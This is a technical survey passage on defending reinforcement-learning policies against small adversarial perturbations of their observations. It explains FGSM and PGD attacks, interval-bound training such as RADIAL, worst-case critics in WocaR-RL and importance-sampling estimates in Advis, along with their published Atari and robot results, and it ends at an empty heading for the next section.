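# Bound-based and attack-based adversarial losses for robust policy learning, and hybrids of the two

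## Attacks on observations and the worst-case loss

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a video game or a robot simulation. The result is called a policy and is usually a neural network. An attacker can completely change a neural network's output by making very small, carefully chosen changes to its input. In a game, changes too faint for a person to notice on the screen can make the policy lose every point.

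Researchers have tried to remove this weakness by adding a second term to the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. A bound-based loss uses provable limits on how far the network's outputs can move under any permitted change to the input. An attack-based loss uses changed inputs that an attack has actually found. Both are substitutes for the worst-case loss, which usually takes too much computation to find exactly. The bound-based loss gives an upper bound on it, and the attack-based loss gives a lower bound. It is not obvious which substitute gives the more robust policy. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (Wu and Vorobeychik, 2022) tested both on four Atari games. The better choice varied by game, and in two of the games the best results came from using one after the other.

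### Policies and how they learn

At each time step, the environment is in a state $s$ and the policy picks an action $a$. The environment then returns a numerical reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. In Pong, the state is the picture on the screen, the actions move the paddle, and the reward is +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, here one game to 21. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, usually with rewards multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 (0.99 in Wu and Vorobeychik's runs) for each step of delay.

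Two training methods come up throughout this subject. The first is the deep Q-network, or DQN. Its network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing as well as possible afterwards, and the policy simply takes the action with the highest estimate. If the estimates were exact, $Q(s,a)$ would equal, on average, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Training penalises the squared gap between the two, which is the squared temporal-difference error. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, write the loss as

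$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DQN}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s',r)}\Big[\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{target}}(s',a')-Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. $Q_{\text{target}}$ is a second network that the training procedure updates only now and then, so that the target does not shift with every step.

The second method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), skips the action values and has the network output the probability $\pi(a|s;\theta)$ of each action. For a robot's joints, where actions are continuous, the network outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution instead. PPO also needs an advantage estimate $A_t$, which measures how much better the action at time $t$ turned out than the policy's usual play from that state. With $\rho_t=\pi(a_t|s_t;\theta)/\pi(a_t|s_t;\theta_{\text{old}})$, the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, the loss is

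$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-c,1+c)\,A_t\big)\big].$$

Raising the probability of an action that went well lowers the loss only until the ratio reaches $1+c$, and reducing the probability of an action that went badly lowers it only until the ratio reaches $1-c$. This clipping limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy.

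### What the attacker may do

Zhang, Chen and colleagues formalized the attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The attacker replaces each observation $s$ with $s+\delta$ before it reaches the policy. The policy chooses its action from $s+\delta$, but the environment continues from the true state $s$. In their example, an error in a car's GPS reading does not move the car, but the car steers as if it were somewhere else and hits a wall. Other work on robust reinforcement learning studies a different problem, in which the adversary changes the world itself, for example a robot's mass or the friction of the floor.

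The attacker's only constraint is $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$, which means that no component of $\delta$ may exceed the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ in absolute value. The budget applies to each observation separately, so perturbing one observation does not reduce the budget for later ones. For simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues apply the budget to normalised sensor readings and set $\epsilon$ to values such as 0.05 and 0.075.

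Budgets for games are written as fractions of 255 because an ordinary digital image stores brightness in 256 levels, so one level is 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 5/255 lets the attacker make each pixel up to five levels brighter or darker, about 2% of the full range. The largest budget in Wu and Vorobeychik's Pong tests, 25/255, is about 10%.

A 2% budget can matter because it limits how far each pixel may move but not how many pixels move, and an 84-by-84 game screen has 7,056 of them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) works out the effect for a linear function with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$. An attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the output by $\epsilon mn$, which grows with the number of inputs. The paper argues that neural networks behave linearly enough for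 the same thing to happen.

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) gave the early demonstration on trained game policies. It perturbed the observations of well-performing policies for four Atari games, trained with DQN and two other algorithms. In many cases a budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. That is about a quarter of one brightness level, so the change would be lost if the image were saved in normal 8-bit format. The result therefore shows that the networks are fragile, not that an attack through a real screen would work. A change of one full brightness level (1/255) is hardly more visible, and with that budget Zhang and colleagues saw an ordinary DQN go from winning Pong 21–0 to losing it 21–0. In Freeway its score fell from 34 to 0.

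Not every undefended policy is this fragile. Oikarinen and colleagues found that an ordinary policy trained with A3C, another algorithm, still got a perfect score in Pong at 3/255, though it collapsed at 5/255. They attribute this partly to a different network architecture and partly to A3C's noisier training. A defence can therefore look good against a DQN baseline because that baseline is easy to beat.

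### FGSM and PGD

To find a harmful $\delta$, an attacker who knows the network's weights can use the same tool as training does, the gradient, but taken with respect to the input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(\theta,s)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the loss the attacker wants to increase. The attack changes every pixel by the full budget, in whichever direction increases $J$. This is the best possible attack if $J$ is linear in the pixels, but otherwise it is a guess based on the gradient at the starting point.

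Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$\delta_{k+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta_k+\eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta J(\theta,s+\delta_k))\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips every component back into the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. A single step from zero with $\eta=\epsilon$ is FGSM again. The number of steps matters when comparing results: Oikarinen and colleagues tested their Atari policies with 10, Wu and Vorobeychik with 30.

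The choice of $J$ also matters, and it is usually not the training loss. Against a DQN, attackers commonly use a cross-entropy that rises as the network moves away from the action it would have taken on the clean observation. They first turn the Q-values into smooth probabilities because, as Huang and colleagues explain, the hard choice of a single best action has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. This attack aims only to change the action, and Wu and Vorobeychik point out that the new action may well be nearly as good.

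### The worst-case loss and the ordering

The quantity a defender would like to reduce is the highest value that the training loss takes anywhere within the budget:

$$\mathcal{L}^*(\theta;s)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(\theta;s+\delta).$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built robust training for image classifiers around this maximum. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of the maximum loss over permitted perturbations. They treat FGSM and PGD as ways to approximate the inner maximum. If that maximum is small, no permitted perturbation can do much harm, even one nobody has thought of. However, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, note that for classifiers, computing it exactly is as hard as solving a verification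 problem known to be NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as networks grow.

What a defender can compute is a number on either side of it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta;s+\delta_{\text{attack}})\ \le\ \mathcal{L}^*(\theta;s)\ \le\ \overline{\mathcal{L}}(\theta;s).$$

The left-hand inequality follows from the definition of a maximum. It holds for any $\delta$ within the budget, even if the attack that found it was trying to increase a different loss $J$. The right-hand inequality requires two steps. The first is to bound the network's outputs over every permitted input, which a method such as interval bound propagation does with little compute. The second is to compute the loss from the least favourable outputs within those bounds. This is easy for the DQN loss because a squared error over an interval is always largest at one of the two ends. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore evaluate both ends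 and keep the larger value.

Suppose the target is 1.0 and the network's estimate on the clean observation is 0.9, for a loss of 0.01. Suppose also that an attacker could push the estimate anywhere from 0.6 to 1.1 within the budget, so the worst-case loss is $0.4^2=0.16$. An attack that only gets the estimate down to 0.7 gives a loss of 0.09, while a loose bound that places the estimate between 0.2 and 1.5 gives $0.8^2=0.64$. Training on the attack's loss, which is too low, may not reduce the harm that the attack missed. The bound's loss is four times the true worst case, so some of the training effort goes into guarding against estimates that no perturbation within the budget can produce.

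Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests that the losses attacks find are often only slightly below the true worst-case loss, though they concede that gradient methods could miss isolated, much higher peaks. Their evidence comes from image classifiers and may not carry over to policies.

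### One step is not an episode

The ordering concerns the loss at a single observation, whereas the owner of a policy cares about the return over a whole game. A wrong action may cost nothing, or it may send the episode down a path from which there is no recovery. Zhang and colleagues write the value of a policy under the strongest attacker as

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_a \pi(a|s+\delta)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big],$$

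where $p$ gives the probability of each next state and $R$ the reward. The attacker in this equation weighs the immediate damage against everything that follows, and no one-step loss does that.

They also prove that the return lost to the strongest attacker, measured from the worst starting state, is at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that a permitted perturbation can cause in any state. The theorem is a good reason to want stable outputs, but the bound is a poor estimate of the return under attack. The constant is $2[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest possible reward. At $\gamma=0.99$ that is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while no discounted return can exceed 100 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore informative only if perturbations shift the action probabilities by less than about one percentage point. A DQN either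 keeps its action or switches completely, so for it the bound is informative only if no action ever changes.

Measuring the worst return directly is no easier. Oikarinen and colleagues call it practically impossible, since the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with episode length. They instead propose the Greedy Worst-Case Reward, which uses output bounds at each step to list the actions that some perturbation might cause, then takes the one the policy rates lowest. In Pong at 1/255, the undefended A3C policy still scored 21, the highest possible score, under a PGD attack, but its Greedy Worst-Case Reward was −21, the lowest possible.

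Attack results can also reveal that the attacks missed the worst case. A larger budget $\epsilon$ allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the true worst-case return cannot rise as $\epsilon$ grows. Yet in Wu and Vorobeychik's Freeway tests, one bound-trained policy scored 9.7 under attack at 10/255, 11.6 at 15/255 and 18.0 at 20/255, even though each score was the lowest from four attacks. At the two larger budgets, the attacks must have missed perturbations that would have lowered the score further.

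### Bounds that do not bound the loss

Some bound-based losses do not belong on the right-hand side of the ordering because they are not upper bounds on the loss. Oikarinen and colleagues built two bound-based losses, and the first is a true upper bound on the perturbed training loss. The second is a penalty that grows when the output intervals of a good action and a clearly worse one come too close or overlap, so that a perturbation might swap their ranking. With a perturbation budget of zero, this penalty is zero while the ordinary DQN loss is generally positive, so the penalty cannot be an upper bound on that loss. It uses provable limits on the outputs to measure how easily a perturbation could change the policy's action.

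Wu and Vorobeychik set out the ordering using the true upper bound, but they ran their bound-based training with the overlap penalty because it performed better for DQN. Their experiments therefore compare attacks with a penalty derived from bounds, which is not quite a comparison of lower and upper bounds on the worst-case loss.

### Weighing clean play against robustness

A policy trained only on an adversarial loss may end up steady and bad at the game. The usual remedy is a weighted sum:

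$$\mathcal{L}=\kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{nom}}+(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{nom}}$ is the ordinary DQN or PPO loss on clean observations and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ can be of either kind. Goodfellow and colleagues already used a sum like this for image classifiers, half clean and half attacked, and said they saw no need to explore other weights. Oikarinen and colleagues used $\kappa=0.8$ for DQN on Atari and 0.5 for PPO. Wu and Vorobeychik mostly let $\kappa$ fall from 1 to 0.5 over a training run, so that the policy meets the adversarial term gradually, but held it at 0.8 in most runs that continued from a network Oikarinen's method had already trained.

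The weighted sum that training minimises need not be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, even when the bound inside it is sound. In the made-up example, with $\kappa=0.8$, the bound of 0.64 gives a total of $0.8\times0.01+0.2\times0.64=0.136$, which is below the true worst case of 0.16. At $\kappa=0.5$ the total is 0.325, which is above the worst case, so $\kappa$ partly determines how pessimistic the training is. The term that $\kappa$ multiplies also varies between papers. De Palma and colleagues, describing earlier work on classifiers, attach it to the bound-based loss instead of the clean one.

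## Training on provable bounds

Every bound-based loss starts from a lower and an upper limit on each of the network's outputs. Training recalculates these limits at every update, so the calculation has to take little compute. It also has to be differentiable, so that gradient descent can adjust the weights to narrow the gap between the limits.

### Passing an interval through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues used in 2018 to train image classifiers, does the calculation one layer at a time. At the input, each component of the observation can lie anywhere within $\epsilon$ of its true value, so it occupies an interval with centre $\mu_j=s_j$ and radius $r_j=\epsilon$. The first layer is affine, which means that it computes $z=Wx+b$ (fully connected and convolutional layers both have this form). Writing $x=\mu+\delta$ with $|\delta_j|\le r_j$ gives, for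 output $i$,

$$z_i=\sum_j W_{ij}\mu_j+b_i+\sum_j W_{ij}\delta_j.$$

Only the last sum depends on the perturbation. It is largest when every $\delta_j$ has size $r_j$ and the same sign as its weight, which makes it $\sum_j|W_{ij}|r_j$, and reversing all the signs gives the smallest value. The outputs therefore lie in intervals with

$$\text{centre}=W\mu+b,\qquad \text{radius}=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. With weights 2 and −1, bias 0.5, inputs centred on 0.3 and 0.4 and a radius of 0.1, the output has centre 0.7 and radius 0.3, so it lies between 0.4 and 1.0.

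The next step is usually a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Its output never falls as its input rises, so the interval $[l,u]$ becomes $[\max(0,l),\max(0,u)]$. IBP converts this interval back into a centre and a radius for the next layer. The whole process takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

IBP computes each output's interval exactly for a single affine layer, but its bounds loosen when layers are stacked because it treats the outputs of one layer as if they could vary independently. Take an input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, $h_1=x+1$ and $h_2=x+2$. Their intervals are $[0,2]$ and $[1,3]$, and a ReLU changes neither. If the next layer computes $h_2-h_1$, the output is always 1, but IBP returns $[-1,3]$.

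CROWN, a method from 2018, reduces this error by carrying straight-line functions of the input instead of plain numbers. A ReLU whose input is always positive is already a straight line, and so is one whose input is always negative. When the input can have either sign, with limits $l<0<u$, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two lines:

$$\lambda z\ \le\ \text{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

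CROWN then works backwards from the output, substituting these lines layer by layer, until the output lies between two linear functions of the observation, whose extremes over the budget are easy to find. In the example with two hidden units, $x$ cancels and CROWN returns exactly 1. The extra accuracy takes more computation, because constructing the lines requires $l$ and $u$ for every hidden unit, and full CROWN makes a backward pass for each layer to get them. CROWN-IBP is a compromise that takes the hidden limits from IBP and makes the backward pass only for the final outputs.

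### RADIAL's two losses for Q-networks

Oikarinen and colleagues named their method RADIAL (Robust ADversarIAl Loss) and used IBP for nearly all of it. Their DQN has a "dueling" design that splits each estimate into the value of the state and the advantage of the action, $Q(s,a)=V(s)+A(s,a)$. The value term is the same for every action, so it cannot affect which action has the highest estimate. They therefore bound only the advantage and leave $V$ at its clean value.

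One of their losses replaces the DQN loss with its worst value over the interval. Let $B=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{target}}(s',a')$ be the training target, and let $\underline Q$ and $\overline Q$ be the lower and upper limits of an estimate. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big\{(B-\underline Q(s,a))^2,(B-\overline Q(s,a))^2\big\}+\sum_{y\ne a}\max\big\{(Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,y))^2,(Q(s,y)-\overline Q(s,y))^2\big\}\Big].$$

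Checking the two limits is enough because squared error is convex. Any estimate between the limits is a weighted average of them, so its squared error is at most the same weighted average of the squared errors at the limits, which cannot exceed the larger of the two.

The sum covers the actions the policy did not take. The ordinary DQN loss ignores them, so their intervals could otherwise stay wide, and a perturbation could make a bad action score higher than a good one. When the budget is zero, the sum disappears and the ordinary loss remains. Because $V$ stays at its clean value, the loss is strictly an upper bound only for perturbations that act through the advantage.

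This upper bound performed worse than the other loss. In Pong it produced a policy that averaged only 9.9 on clean observations. In Freeway its policy scored 21.75 at every budget tested, while the other loss gave 33.2 on clean observations. The bounds certified that no perturbation of 1/255 could change any of the Freeway policy's actions. That policy seems to have become robust by hardly reacting to the screen. The upper-bound loss penalises any change in the outputs, including changes that would never alter an action.

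The better loss penalises only movement that could make the policy choose a worse action. Oikarinen and colleagues compare the lower limit of the action taken, $a$, with the upper limit of every other action $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\cdot\max\big(0,\ \overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+0.5\,Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\big)\Big],$$

$$Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)=\max\big(0,\ Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big).$$

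Suppose the action taken has an estimate of 2.0 and a lower limit of 1.7. A second action has an estimate of 1.0 and an upper limit of 1.3. The intervals are 0.4 apart, but the margin term requires a gap of 0.5, so the penalty is $1.0\times0.1=0.1$. A third action has an estimate of 1.9 and an upper limit of 2.2, so its interval overlaps heavily with the first action's. Its penalty is only $0.1\times0.55=0.055$, because switching to an action that is nearly as good does little harm. Training treats $Q_{\text{diff}}$ as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise the network could lower the penalty by giving all actions similar estimates.

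The size of the margin can greatly affect the resulting policy. If the intervals shrank to single points, the gap between two actions would be exactly $Q_{\text{diff}}$, so the method requires half the largest possible gap. With no margin, the policies did not become robust enough. With a quarter instead of a half, the clean RoadRunner score fell from 44,495 to 20,385, though BankHeist barely changed. With three quarters, each game had a low score that was the same at every budget (896 in BankHeist and 4,870 in RoadRunner), which Oikarinen and colleagues attribute to the policy collapsing into something simple. They chose one half for simplicity and did not tune it.

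The penalty is also zero when the action taken has the lowest estimate, which can happen when the policy explores at random. A symmetric version that also covers actions rated above the one taken raised the BankHeist score at 5/255 from 1,182.5 to 1,305, but cut the clean RoadRunner score to 34,905.

The main difference from SA-DQN is that the margin scales with the estimates. SA-DQN is a DQN that Zhang and colleagues trained with a state-adversarial regulariser, which penalises how far a perturbation can change the policy's output. It is trained towards a gap of 1 between actions, whatever their estimates. When the true values of two actions differ by less than 1, the network can reach that gap only by overestimating one or underestimating the other. Oikarinen and colleagues found that SA-DQN consistently overestimated the return in a Freeway episode.

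*DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses interval separation, in radio engineering. It trains a Q-network to choose channels and power levels under jamming, and compresses the Q-value intervals until the best action's interval no longer overlaps with the others. In simulations, this network stayed completely stable for sensing errors within the chosen limit, while a version trained on PGD perturbations fluctuated slightly.

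### A worst-case policy for PPO

The overlap penalty needs a separate output for each action, and a policy that controls a robot's joints has no such outputs. For PPO, RADIAL therefore uses an upper bound on the loss. It substitutes a worst-case policy for the current one:

$$\hat\pi(a_t|s_t)=\begin{cases}\underline\pi(a_t|s_t) & \text{if } A_t\ge0,\\ \overline\pi(a_t|s_t) & \text{if } A_t<0.\end{cases}$$

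The loss uses $\hat\pi(a_t|s_t)$, which is the lowest probability a perturbation could give the action if its advantage is positive, and the highest if its advantage is negative. The ratio $\hat\rho_t=\hat\pi(a_t|s_t)/\pi(a_t|s_t;\theta_{\text{old}})$ replaces $\rho_t$ in the PPO loss, which is otherwise unchanged. The result is an upper bound because, when the advantage is positive, the clipped loss never rises as the ratio rises, so the smallest ratio gives the largest loss. The reverse holds when the advantage is negative.

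With discrete actions, the limits on a probability come from the scores that the network turns into probabilities. The upper limit combines the action's own highest score with the lowest scores of all the others. With continuous actions, only the mean of the policy's Gaussian depends on the observation, so a perturbation cannot change its spread. IBP gives an interval $[\underline\mu_i,\overline\mu_i]$ for each of the $k$ components of the mean. The probability density of an action depends on its scaled squared distance from the mean, $d=\sum_i(a_i-\mu_i)^2/\sigma_i^2$, and the two limits are

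$$\underline\pi=\frac{e^{-\overline d/2}}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^k\det\Sigma}},\qquad \overline\pi=\frac{e^{-\underline d/2}}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^k\det\Sigma}}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the diagonal matrix of the variances $\sigma_i^2$, and the $\pi$ under the root is the mathematical constant. The largest distance $\overline d$ occurs when each component of the mean is at the end of its interval farther from the action. The smallest distance $\underline d$ occurs when each component is as close to the action as its interval allows.

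For example, suppose one joint has a standard deviation of 0.5, an action of 0.5, a clean mean of 0.2 and an interval for the mean from 0 to 0.4. If the action had a good result, the worst-case policy moves the mean to 0, and the action's density falls to 73% of its clean value. If the action had a bad result, the mean moves to 0.4 and the density rises to 117%. Minimising the loss narrows the interval and also moves the mean so that even the unfavourable end of the interval gives good actions a high probability.

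Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, report that RADIAL's released code uses a different PPO loss from the one in the RADIAL paper. The code takes the minimum over the lower, upper and clean ratios, each with and without clipping. The two losses should still be equal as long as the clean ratio lies between the other two, because the smallest of the six terms then always comes from the lower ratio for a good action and from the upper ratio for a bad one.

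### What RADIAL achieved in games

For Atari, Oikarinen and colleagues started with an ordinary DQN that Zhang and colleagues had released after 6 million steps of training. They trained it for another 4.5 million steps with the overlap penalty, raising the perturbation budget from 0 to 1/255 over the first 4 million. The table gives the average scores they published in 2021, under a 10-step PGD attack on every frame. Both methods used a budget of 1/255 in training, so the last two columns show scores under attacks with larger budgets.

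| Game | Policy | Clean | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.75 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.05 | 27.65 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.35 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,237.6 | 1,237.0 | 1,213.0 | 1,130.0 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,348 | 1,182.5 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
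| | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

At the budget used in training, RADIAL and SA-DQN are tied in Pong and nearly tied in RoadRunner. RADIAL leads in Freeway and BankHeist, but it also leads there on clean observations, so its lead reflects better play more than better robustness. The large differences appear at a budget of 5/255, where SA-DQN loses almost every point in Pong and most of its score in RoadRunner.

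RADIAL also trained faster, taking 17 hours including the ordinary training at the start, against 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware. Part of the speedup comes from IBP, whose looser bounds seem to work well with the overlap penalty. Switching RADIAL to CROWN-IBP left Pong unchanged and lowered RoadRunner's clean score from 44,495 to 35,240. In Freeway, it raised the clean score to 34.0 but lowered the score at 5/255 from 29.1 to 25.75. The BankHeist comparison is less clear. CROWN-IBP scored 1,328.5 at 5/255, above the 1,182.5 in the main results, but the appendix comparing the two methods lists plain IBP at 1,348, apparently the figure for 3/255. SA-DQN depended much more on tight bounds, and scored zero in BankHeist even on clean observations when trained with IBP.

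The PPO version of RADIAL did well on ProcGen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically. Oikarinen and colleagues trained on 200 levels and tested on the full range. On Fruitbot's full range, ordinary PPO's score fell from 26.1 on clean observations to 8.5 under perturbations of 5/255, while RADIAL's fell only from 26.1 to 25.8. In Jumper, however, RADIAL lowered the clean score on the training levels from 8.7 to 6.6. Each run also took about 8 hours instead of 4.

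### Greedy worst-case reward

The Greedy Worst-Case Reward, which has the policy play its lowest-rated possible action at each step, needs no attack. It counts an action as possible if the output limits do not rule it out:

$$\Gamma(s)=\big\{i:\ \overline\pi_i(s)\ \ge\ \max_j\underline\pi_j(s)\big\}.$$

No perturbation can make the policy choose an action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound. Actions are rated by their probabilities under the clean observation, or by their Q-values for a DQN. The computation grows only linearly with episode length.

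Greedily taking the lowest-rated action at each step does not always lead to the lowest total reward, since a mildly bad move now can set up a much worse one later. To measure the error, Oikarinen and colleagues also searched every sequence of allowed actions, which was feasible only for the first 80 frames of Freeway, and checked whether the policy was still guaranteed to score its first point. The greedy method and the full search agreed in every episode at three of the five budgets they tried. At the other two, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and in the remaining three the greedy method wrongly indicated that the point was guaranteed. This is a small test on a simple game, and greedy errors have more time to build up over a full episode.

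The metric can also be too pessimistic, because loose bounds leave actions in $\Gamma(s)$ that no real perturbation could cause. SA-DQN scored 44,300 in RoadRunner under PGD at 1/255 and zero on the greedy metric, so its true worst case could be anywhere between the two. RADIAL's 45,770 on the same metric is stronger evidence of robustness, because the bounds proved that 99.4% of its actions could not change. The metric therefore favours policies trained on such bounds, and a low score can mean either that a policy is fragile or that its bounds are loose.

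### WocaR-RL: learning a worst-case value

The greedy metric covers a whole episode, but RADIAL's training losses still treat each step separately. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates what this misses with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both routes earn the same reward when nobody interferes, and training can make the policy's actions equally stable on both. But one small deviation on the route past the bomb is fatal, so the policy should prefer the other route, a preference it won't learn from any penalty on unstable outputs.

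Their method, WocaR-RL (for worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), trains a second network to estimate the return under the strongest attacker. It starts from the set of actions that an attacker could induce in a state $s$:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s,\pi)=\{a:\ \pi(\tilde s)=a\ \text{ for some }\ \|\tilde s-s\|_\infty\le\epsilon\}.$$

The second network, the worst-attack critic $\underline Q$, then learns from the target

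$$\underline y=r+\gamma\min_{\hat a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s',\pi)}\underline Q(s',\hat a).$$

This target differs from the ordinary DQN target only in using the worst next action an attacker could cause instead of the best one. Suppose the next state offers one action worth 10 and another worth 2. The next state counts as 2 if the attacker can induce either action, and as 10 if the policy is stable there and the attacker can induce only the first. Repeated updates carry these low values back to earlier states, so the critic assigns a low value to the road past the bomb long before the policy reaches it.

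Liang and colleagues prove that, with the exact set of inducible actions, repeating this update converges to the policy's true return under the strongest attacker. The exact set is too hard to compute, so they use output limits to find a larger set that is certain to contain it. For discrete actions, they apply essentially the same test as the greedy metric. For continuous actions, the set is every action between the limits on the mean. The minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, so the update converges to a lower bound on the true return. By contrast, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning may fail to find the strongest attack, which makes the policy look safer than it is.

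The policy loss adds two terms to the ordinary one:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}-\kappa_{\text{wst}}\,\frac1N\sum_t\sum_a\pi(a|s_t)\,\underline Q(s_t,a)+\kappa_{\text{reg}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}.$$

The middle term rewards the policy for choosing actions with a high worst-case value. The last term is a state-adversarial regulariser that weights each state by $w(s)=\max_aQ(s,a)-\min_aQ(s,a)$, the gap between the values of its best and worst actions. In Pong, a state with the ball near the policy's paddle gets a high weight. The critic learns from transitions already collected during training, so the method needs no extra interaction with the environment. On Atari, Liang and colleagues report a training time of 18 hours, compared with 17 for RADIAL.

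They also tested the Atari policies with PA-AD, which is a harder test than PGD because its adversary is learned. In Pong, with a perturbation budget of 3/255, WocaR-RL scored 19.7, SA-DQN 18.7 and RADIAL 13.2. In BankHeist, the scores were 754, 489 and 508, in the same order. RADIAL and SA-DQN had both scored a perfect 21 in Pong under PGD at that budget, so RADIAL's 2021 results looked strong partly because the attack was weak.

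The lower bound holds for the theoretical update but not for the trained critic, which is a neural network with errors. For continuous actions, the method also searches for the minimum with 50 steps of gradient descent, which may not reach it. In two robot tasks, the critic's estimates rose and fell with the measured return under PA-AD, but they were on a different scale, so the comparison cannot show that they stayed below it. According to Andam and colleagues, the released code leaves out the state weights and computes the inducible actions for a budget of 0.01 in every robot task, although the usual test budgets for those tasks run from 0.05 to 0.15. A critic trained that way estimates the damage from a much weaker attacker than the one in the tests.

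### Advis: reweighting recorded episodes

Advis (for adversarial importance sampling), which Andam and colleagues published in September 2026, estimates the return under attack without a second network. It uses importance sampling, which estimates how a new policy would perform from episodes recorded with an old one. If the new policy is half as likely as the old one to produce the recorded actions, that episode gets half the weight. The environment's probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel out, so the weight depends only on the action probabilities.

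Here the new policy is RADIAL's worst-case policy $\hat\pi$, with its Gaussian closed form. For $N$ recorded episodes with returns $G_i$, the weight of an episode and the estimated return are

$$\omega_i=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\hat\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi(a_t|s_t;\theta_{\text{old}})},\qquad \hat G_{\text{wc}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\omega_i\,G_i.$$

RADIAL uses the same ratios one at a time, whereas Advis multiplies them. An episode that depended on a long run of good but easily disturbed decisions therefore gets a very small weight, which lowers the estimated worst-case return $\hat G_{\text{wc}}$. Training can then maximise $\hat G_{\text{wc}}$ directly, minimise the squared gap between it and the clean return, or penalise the gap only when $\hat G_{\text{wc}}$ is below the clean return. None of these objectives was best in every environment Andam and colleagues tried.

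Multiplying many ratios makes the estimate unstable. If every ratio is 0.9, the weight after 100 steps is about 0.00003, and a few episodes with larger weights would determine the estimate. Advis therefore works on short windows of an episode and raises the budget gradually, so the worst-case policy stays close to the real one early in training. It also uses versions of the estimator that divide by the sum of the weights, which adds a small bias but makes the estimate much steadier. In the paper's comparison of estimators, these versions generally produced more robust policies.

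Andam and colleagues describe their estimators of the worst-case return as unbiased, or at least consistent, meaning that the error vanishes as the number of episodes grows. These properties hold only relative to $\hat\pi$, which is not quite a policy that an attacker could bring about. A real attacker must choose a perturbation before the policy draws its action, whereas $\hat\pi$ uses a separate worst-case perturbation for each possible action, so its probabilities may not add up to one. It also sorts actions into good and bad by their advantage in clean play, although an action that is good in clean play may lead to a state that an attacker can exploit. The first simplification makes the estimate too pessimistic and the second can make it too optimistic, so the estimate is not a bound in either direction, unlike the fixed point of WocaR-RL's update.

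In exchange, Advis trains faster than RADIAL and WocaR-RL. In one simulated robot task, with similar batch sizes, Advis took about 1.4 times as long to train as ordinary PPO, while the other two took at least twice as long as PPO. Andam and colleagues also report that Advis had the highest worst-case returns of the six defences they compared.

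## Training on generated attacks

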